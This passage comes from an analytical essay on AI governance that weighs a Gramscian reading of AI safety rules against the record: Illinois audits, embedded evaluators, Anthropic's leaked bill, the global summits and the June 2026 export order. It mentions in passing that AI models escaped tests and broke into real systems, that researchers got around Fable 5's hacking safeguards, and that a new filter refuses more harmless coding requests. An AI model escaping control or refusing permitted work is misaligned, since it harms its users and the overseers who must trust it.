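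Amodei believes Anthropic played a key part in passing the law, but timing may have mattered as much. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the model's ability to find security flaws changed the debate. Illinois legislators voted in May, when a developer's promise may have seemed less adequate than it had in 2025.

The audit has some force. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports any material deviation from the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*,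 a developer that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer can also forbid the auditor to copy documents, restrict its note-taking, or require it to read everything on the developer's premises. Even the Attorney General gets only a redacted report, whereas SB 1047 would have given that office the full one. Above all, the auditor checks compliance with rules that the developer largely writes, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily.

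California has since gone further. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. If these organisations assess the models themselves and not only a company's paperwork, their work will be closer to what critics originally wanted. The AI Now Institute had attacked an early version of SB 813 because it let companies use a certificate as a defence against lawsuits, so much will depend on whom the state designates. Neither law includes a shutdown duty.

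### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 the two largest American developers gave outsiders access, though no law required it. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access much like an employee's. It likened them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

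A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These assessors may learn more than an Illinois auditor will, since they can observe a company's behavior as well as read its filings. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates their independence. An examiner works for the state, and a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote much of the arrangement themselves, and no statute requires either company to renew it.

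A Gramscian would see a familiar move in the companies granting a critic's demand as a favour before anyone can impose it as a duty. The benign reading is that the companies are trying out something legislators could later require, as they did with safety frameworks. If METR keeps its desks after publishing its first seriously damaging report, the access is worth more than the contract suggests.

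### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October, the day after Anthropic's announcement about METR, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft, which safety advocates strongly disliked, required outside evaluation of frontier models and gave the federal government a way to block them.

Critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, based on their earlier Great American AI Act draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's version weaker in two main respects. Evaluators needed no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

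The blocking power was also weak. To use it, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California law calls catastrophic. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

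California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define the risks that a developer must address. Critics had accepted this definition as a modest duty on companies, but Anthropic's draft uses it to limit when the government may act against a developer.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. Illinois had agreed to accept federal rules in place of its own only if they required audits at least as strict, but a federal override could make that condition ineffective. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law (The American Bazaar, 2026).

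Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his full statement, he said he wanted to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

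Cimino was firmer about the power to block a model. He said it was substantial and needed protection against abuse, though the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. He offered to discuss the damage thresholds further. Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

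Anthropic therefore promised to rewrite only the clause on which government makes the rules, and it defended the clause on who can stop a release. None of the three state laws lets officials block a model, so the draft offered a new power, at least on paper. Calvin thought the draft would nonetheless make a blocking order harder to obtain than under existing law. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency from suspending a model, while Cimino said it did not affect national security powers or export controls.

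In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the draft and admitted he had never read it. He said it was meant to turn Anthropic's policy proposals into legal language for congressional offices that had asked for it, and was never a serious push for a bill. If so, the draft is weak evidence of a plan, but it is still decent evidence of what a leading developer's staff wrote when they were free to write what they wanted.

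### Compromise or absorption?

Every law that passes is weaker than somebody wanted, so a weakened law is not enough to show *trasformismo*. In *trasformismo*, critics win concessions on everything except the developers' vital interest, the decision to train or release a model, and those concessions leave the critics less willing or less able to press for more. In an ordinary compromise, either side may lose something vital, depending on its votes and allies.

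Illinois kept the audit, but no law kept the shutdown duty, even though the audit was the heavier burden for developers of closed models. An audit costs a developer money every year and shows its private documents to outsiders. The shutdown duty would have required little of a closed model's developer, which can already switch off a service that runs on its own machines. This suggests that legislators did not simply drop the most burdensome requirements, and it is the best evidence for absorption in the record. It is not conclusive, because SB 1047's supporters had made shutdown the symbol of a bill that failed, and later sponsors may have avoided it for that reason alone.

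Illinois looks like absorption by the first half of the test. Neither the auditor nor the state can delay a release. The closest thing to a licence is a rule that a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, and that rule gives officials no power to judge the model.

Later events suggest that the concession neither tamed critics nor stopped legislators from adding to it. Encode sponsored SB 53 and accepted its limits, yet a year later Encode's general counsel said that Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". California passed stronger rules on evaluation two months after Illinois. Amodei says Anthropic has itself been promoting bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

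It is therefore unclear whether the concession in Illinois is substantial, and it will probably remain so until the first audits in 2028. The concession would look substantial if an auditor reported a serious deviation and a lawsuit or a delayed model release followed. A series of clean reports on vague frameworks would instead support the Gramscian reading.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much easier to classify. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would no longer decide for themselves whether to train these systems, so passing the bill would be more than a limited concession and would count heavily against the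 theory.

The bill's failure to pass so far is very weak evidence that legislators defer to AI developers. Most bills fail, and legislators have other reasons to reject a ban on a widely used technology.

How Congress handles the idea will matter more. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. An enforceable ban would still affect the developers' vital interest. A duty to describe how they manage self-improvement would keep the term but drop the demand for a ban, much as international agencies once adopted the term "self-reliance" without the demand behind it. Anthropic's draft already had provisions for handling the risks of automated AI research, which Hashim counted among its improvements on the FRONTIER Act. Those provisions may well be useful, but they fall short of the prohibition Casar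 is asking for.

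## International forums and countries outside the core

Cox expected a leading country's rules to spread abroad through international organisations, which present them as rules for everybody. Since 2023 governments have set up several initiatives that could do this for AI safety, including a series of world summits, a G7 code of conduct, a network of testing institutes and two scientific panels. If the theory holds, these initiatives should have carried the safety framework to countries that did not help create it, and the summits did roughly that for a little over a year.

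### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government called the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and chose to focus it on the dangers of the most capable models, such as misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It invited China as well as its allies, and included AI companies and researchers alongside ministers. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. They agreed that the risks were serious but took on no specific duties.

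The safety framework entered government thinking through a paper that British officials published a few days before the summit. They recommended a list of practices to frontier developers, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy about five weeks earlier. Officials have seldom adopted a company's concept so quickly or in wording so close to the company's own. But METR was promoting the same idea, so Anthropic may not have been the only source.

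Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues thought the governments at Bletchley had asked the wrong questions. Much of the discussion concerned how to test models before release, but they wanted governments to ask who controls AI, who decides when to deploy it and who benefits. Officials spoke of a turning point in history but settled for voluntary commitments and "light-touch" safety institutes.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024 in two tiers, which matched the order of consultation that Cox described. On the first day, the leaders of ten rich countries and the EU agreed a declaration, and sixteen companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ministers from a wider group met on the second day, when 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, joined the EU in promising to work on thresholds for severe risks. The companies had already committed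 to setting their own thresholds.

The commitments were also flexible enough, as Cox would expect, for Naver in South Korea, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu in China to sign the same text as OpenAI.

The companies had until the next summit, in Paris, to publish their frameworks. Of the twelve companies that now have one, nine published it after the Seoul summit, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon shortly before Paris. Some signatories missed the deadline, but the timing is good evidence that a diplomatic forum changed what companies did.

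### From safety to investment

| Summit | What governments signed | Who stayed out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A leaders' declaration by 10 countries and the EU, and a ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU | China, which took part on the second day but did not sign | Safety, with innovation and inclusion added |
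| Paris, February 2025 | A statement by about 60 countries and organisations | The United States and Britain | Investment and AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration by 86 countries and two organisations, with a few more joining later | No major AI power | Access, development and sovereignty |

France hosted the third summit with India as co-chair and named it the AI Action Summit. The companies' Seoul deadline therefore fell at a meeting that was mostly not about safety. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. China and India signed the final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text was vague about global governance and included too little on national security.

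In *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, former UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos argues that governments competing for investment hesitate to impose rules that might drive the leading companies away, and that the summits have become places to announce data-centre deals. In Paris, she recalls, the press wrote about the money France had secured and paid little attention to its public-interest projects. Ramos has a stake in the argument, since she oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which the summits largely bypassed. But events in New Delhi a year later fit her account.

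That meeting, the AI Impact Summit, was the first of the series in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also mentioned a "$200 billion boost" for India in the headline. The signatories included the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran, according to the American news site MeriTalk. They agreed on seven areas for cooperation, starting with "democratizing AI resources". Another was secure and trusted AI, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found only voluntary initiatives in the text and no concrete commitments.

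About three times as many governments signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley. The New Delhi signatories included the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris text. This is hard to read as growing consent to safety norms, because signing required very little of governments, and even one that rejected capability thresholds could readily sign.

India was the main influence on the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU governments eight days before the summit, already opened with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR, reports that the adopted text kept the motto and demanded that everyone share fairly in AI's benefits. The Indian government portal Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration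 on AI Impact* also lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's main points.

The New Delhi meeting counts against the theory, which predicts that delegates from the periphery will take part in a forum without changing its basic terms. India, a lower-income country, hosted the meeting, led the drafting and changed the meeting's topic.

A Gramscian could answer that the companies absorbed the new subject as well. Ramos thinks the summit's defining image was Prime Minister Narendra Modi surrounded by technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A government that pursues "sovereignty" by inviting these companies to build data centres gets computing power on its own soil but may depend on them more than before. Cox's example of self-reliance followed a similar course.

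The answer is plausible, but it changes what the theory explains. A developer can gain customers, sites and political allies at a summit where nobody mentions its safety framework. The companies can therefore lead commercially without leading on safety norms, and the later summits are evidence only of their commercial leadership.

The word "safety" was disappearing from the names of institutions. CSIS points to the retitled summits, to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute, and to its American counterpart. Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026), in *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI*, tried to measure the shift by counting words in official documents. In the American ones, "risk management" fell from 79 mentions in 2023 to none in 2025, and "safety" from 12 to 1. These counts exaggerate the change because the 2023 document was the government's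 AI Risk Management Framework, while the 2025 one was a plan for winning a technological race. Even so, the new names and the word counts both indicate a move away from the language of safety.

### The G7 code and the testing institutes

Smaller bodies kept working on safety after the summits had turned to other topics. In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. Developers are to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and publish their risk management policies. The code resembles a safety framework but is less strict, because it has no thresholds at which developers must stop.

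The OECD runs the code's reporting system, which opened in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, most of them American or Japanese.

Japan also started a "Friends Group" for other governments that supported the process, and 49 countries and regions had joined by its launch in May 2024. Seven governments and the EU had already agreed the rules, so the newcomers were endorsing a finished text, which is close to Cox's picture of an informal hierarchy. However, joining required governments to do very little, so membership is poor evidence that any of them changed its own rules. Ramich and colleagues call the OECD the "normative core" of the American and European approach, and find that China prefers to promote its own approach at the International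 Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which every state has a seat.

Government AI testing institutes have formed a network with ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States). It dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members met in Seoul in July 2026, with people from industry and civil society, and completed their first joint guidance on evaluating models, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

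Guidance of this kind may matter more than a leaders' declaration. Safety frameworks depend on tests, and a regulator in Nairobi or Singapore that wants to check a framework will probably start from the methods the network recommends. The American government has also stayed in the network under a president who opposes state laws on frontier AI, and it seems readier to support technical work on AI safety than diplomacy. The guidance is only a few months old, so it is not yet known whether it will change any national rule.

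Kenya is the only lower-income member. India opened a safety institute of its own in 2025 but does not belong.

### Who writes and who comments

Assessing Cox's fourth feature, the co-optation of people from the periphery, requires knowing who does what inside these bodies. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, lists its contributors by role and employer. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al.) lists 33 writers besides the chair. None gives an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though two are independent and an employer's address doesn't show where a person comes from. The secretariat is based at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

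Lower-income countries are better represented among the advisers and reviewers. The 24 senior advisers include professors from Brazil and Chile. The African Centre for Technology Studies, the Indian software association NASSCOM, the Kenyan company Qhala and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda reviewed drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did too, and the writers decided which of the reviewers' comments to use.

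The 2026 edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. This narrower scope moves away from some of the priorities in the foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. He wrote that for India and the Global South safety is closely tied to inclusion and capable institutions, and he called for fair access to computing power and data.

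Bengio says the team narrowed the report's scope after wide consultation, partly to avoid duplicating a new UN panel. That is a more ordinary explanation than inclusion on the core's terms, which is what this looks like. The report still covers effects on jobs and has a section on open-weight models. It also notes that AI use probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, while more than half the population uses it in some countries. Governments of countries where few people use AI can reasonably put access first.

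Another sentence in Vaishnaw's foreword is better evidence for the theory. In it, he commends capability thresholds and "'if-then' safety commitments" as practical ways to prevent serious failures. A few weeks before the New Delhi summit, a minister from outside the core had adopted the framework's vocabulary and was recommending it to others.

The obvious comparison is the UN panel, which has 40 members from all UN regions who serve in a personal capacity, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Scientists from poorer countries therefore belong to the body that writes the assessment, and the leading state opposed their appointment. Neither fact fits Cox's account of how a hegemonic institution forms.

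The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to a summary by the research institute IISD, its members warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. A more representative group of experts therefore shared much of the frontier developers' alarm, which weakens the suspicion that only a few rich countries are worried. The panel has not yet shown whether it would choose the same remedy.

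Governments discussed the findings at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, according to the United Nations (2026), and 163 countries sent delegations. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that the General Assembly had tied the Dialogue to development goals and to closing digital divides. Its agenda was therefore never mainly about frontier models. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the main themes as unequal access, capacity, human rights and the protection of children. Delegates from developing countries wanted the means to build and govern AI, not just use it. The chairs issued a non-binding summary, and a second meeting will follow in New York in May 2027.

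CSIS noted that Global South voices were absent from the making of the EU Code and the state bills. Their absence does not by itself support the theory, because a bloc that wanted their consent would have invited them. But it is only weak evidence against the theory, because nobody would expect California's legislature to include delegates from Kenya or Brazil.

The international bodies are a fairer test. People from lower-income countries mostly serve as advisers and reviewers in work on how to test frontier models, but act as chairs and drafters in work on access and development. They have not rewritten the safety framework in either area. Hegemony would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because most people who have tested a frontier model work in a few rich countries. The Indian and UN texts do rule out the stronger claim that delegates from the periphery simply took the core's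 ideas back to their own countries.

### South Korea, India and Japan

South Korea came closest to adopting the safety framework model. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect in January 2026. Companies whose systems exceed a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the American figure, and added further conditions.

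South Korea also changed a good deal. Companies send their results to the science ministry and need not publish a framework. Most of the act concerns other matters, such as labels on AI-generated content and duties for "high-impact" uses in areas like health care, hiring and lending, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk one. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. When the act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model yet met the conditions for the frontier duties.

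Korean legislators had been working on AI bills since before Bletchley, so the Seoul summit may not explain the law they passed. The number came from Washington and the categories largely from Brussels, and either could have reached Seoul without a summit. In other respects the law resembles Cox's passive revolution, since legislators imported the wording, no popular movement demanded it, and enforcement has barely begun. South Korea is an awkward example of a periphery, though, because it has its own developers and helped to host the forum that spread the practice. One of those developers, Naver, published a framework a month after the summit.

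India did not adopt the model. Its technology ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 and proposed no new law for the time being. The drafting committee adapted the guidelines' seven principles from a report for India's central bank on AI in finance, so the starting point was domestic. The guidelines call for voluntary measures, a national database of AI incidents and a way of assessing risk that suits Indian conditions.

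The same ministry was willing to use compulsion on other issues. In February 2026, after officials had seen deepfakes do harm in India, it required online platforms to label synthetic media and to take down unlawful content within three hours of an official order. For catastrophic risks, Vaishnaw praised if-then commitments in a foreword, but his ministry did not require any company to make one. His praise is evidence that the idea had become respectable, though weak evidence of consent in the stronger sense, in which a government gives something up for the sake of a norm.

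Japan did not copy the model, although it might have seemed the most likely of the three to do so because it had led the Hiroshima process. Its AI law of May 2025 contains no fines and relies on guidance and companies' cooperation. Japan has therefore promoted a safety code abroad while asking less of developers at home than California does.

### A settled norm or a neglected one?

A norm may drop out of diplomacy because everyone has accepted it. Governments do not hold summits on whether to test medicines before sale, for example. On this view, the silence in New Delhi would be a sign of success, since the EU and California had already turned the framework into law and others were following.

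Some governments invoked the norm when AI next alarmed them, as would be expected if they had come to take it for granted. On 22 September 2026, after AI models had escaped from tests and broken into real systems, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for control of frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore among them. Using much of the developers' own vocabulary, they asked for transparent safety measures, outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and a meeting of states whenever AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

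But they wanted states, rather than companies, to agree on the thresholds. Testing before release would be mandatory, and a new international body might set standards and verify that developers comply. They also asked that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation, which is closer to the Indian minister's concerns than to anything in SB 53. A treaty containing all these terms would remove much of the control that the American laws left to developers.

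The call is therefore mixed evidence. The developers' description of the problem had survived two summits that mostly ignored it, and in these countries it looks like common sense. Their preferred division of authority had been less successful.

No law in India requires a framework, so silence on the subject there does not show that the matter is settled, and neither does silence in Washington. The framework has succeeded only in some regions, and Cox's mechanism explains that success only up to the Seoul pledge. The American and European rules that followed did not depend on the summits.

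Diplomats will have more chances to revive it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 and intends to push for developing countries to take part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey has warned against a meeting that produces only a nice group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*).

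Britain, France, Japan, India, China and the United States did not sign the September call, so it lacked the governments that could have given it force. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that China and the United States discussed AI with each other that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. Most of the companies that would have to submit to the new body are American, and only the US government could readily make them do so.

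## Government force and the June 2026 export order

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everybody the same evening. Gramsci expected force to back up consent, so the order does not by itself count against the theory. Whom the government used force against matters more, as does whether it was enforcing the developers' norms or overriding them.

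### An old quarrel and a voluntary scheme

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Trump administration. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon wanted to use any model it bought "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models in government work, and the company went to court. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

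The companies and the government still cooperated on testing. On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the machine-written news site Machine Herald (2026). Anthropic also says it spent ten weeks that spring working with officials on the approach behind Trump's next executive order.

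Trump signed that order on 2 June. He had rejected a more ambitious draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Under the order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order also says it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

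The June order gave the government, not the developer, the job of setting the danger threshold, but left the developer free to stay out.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. A few trusted organisations got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to defend their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

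At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

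The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, could get around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model found software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older models and found that several could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

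Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to the government's power to block releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe ones through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that recalling models over a single narrow flaw would halt new releases across the industry if applied to every developer.

On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier access, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so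 and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Treating access as an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly.

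Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce gave two grounds for the order. The first was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second was a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly because the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of America's allies.

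A larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users send requests and receive replies without ever seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce had none.

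Commerce would probably answer that a foreign laboratory could use Fable's replies to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic had often warned that Chinese laboratories were doing this. But the same export rules let companies give compiled programs to foreigners in America, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from them.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left the legal theory largely untested. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). In July the department's head of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision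 and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

Other developers now had to consider what might happen if they declined a government request. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step", and a wider release followed on 9 July. Because OpenAI agreed two weeks after 12 June, its agreement is weaker evidence of consent than it would have been before that date. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House finds a security risk in its model.

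Officials finished the framework for voluntary testing by 1 August and reviewed it three days later with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In September more than 25 groups from the left and the right asked for its release, arguing that secrecy favoured the largest developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview, though Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies at the August meeting. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

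The administration continued to describe all this as partnership. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines under the accord, one of which gives the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Illinois will not require its audits until 2028. The federal government has therefore taken up outside audits, one of the critics' oldest demands, but only through a non-binding agreement with the companies.

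### What Europeans said and what they did

European politicians reacted to the shutdown within days. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Britain.

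European politicians disagreed about what the episode meant for safety. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own AI. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep relying on access that a foreign government could switch off. But she also thought Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

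There is much less evidence that anyone changed supplier. The actions Nolan lists all came before the order. The European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with the French company Qwant's, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft. The European Commission published its plan for technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the shutdown. Its goal is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Four days after the order, investors were reportedly discussing a $3.5 billion investment in the French developer Mistral, but those talks had probably begun before it.

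Nolan and AI Frontiers both wrote within a week of the shutdown, too soon for a government to have moved a contract, but neither names a European government or company that had even decided to switch because of it. The closest thing to a change in business practice is legal advice from July, when Spencer Fane told company lawyers to add contract terms for a model that a government suddenly withdraws, and suggested that customers might start requiring suppliers to have a substitute ready. These measures would protect companies against another shutdown, but the advice doesn't show that any company had moved to a domestic or open-weight model.

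Customers also had little reason to hurry. GPT-5.5, which the controls did not cover, was comparable to Fable according to AI Frontiers. A European company could replace one American developer with another that also had a safety framework. The shutdown therefore tested how much Europe depended on a single supplier, but it is weak evidence of whether Europeans would keep the safety norms if that meant giving something up. The September call by 21 countries is better evidence. The shutdown had not turned their leaders against safety rules, though it may have strengthened their wish to write the rules themselves.

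### Washington against the states

The federal government had meanwhile been trying to stop American states from writing their own AI rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. The White House also considered using federal grants to pressure states not to enforce them, 高 reports. The Justice Department later joined an xAI lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In Congress, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have temporarily blocked some state laws.

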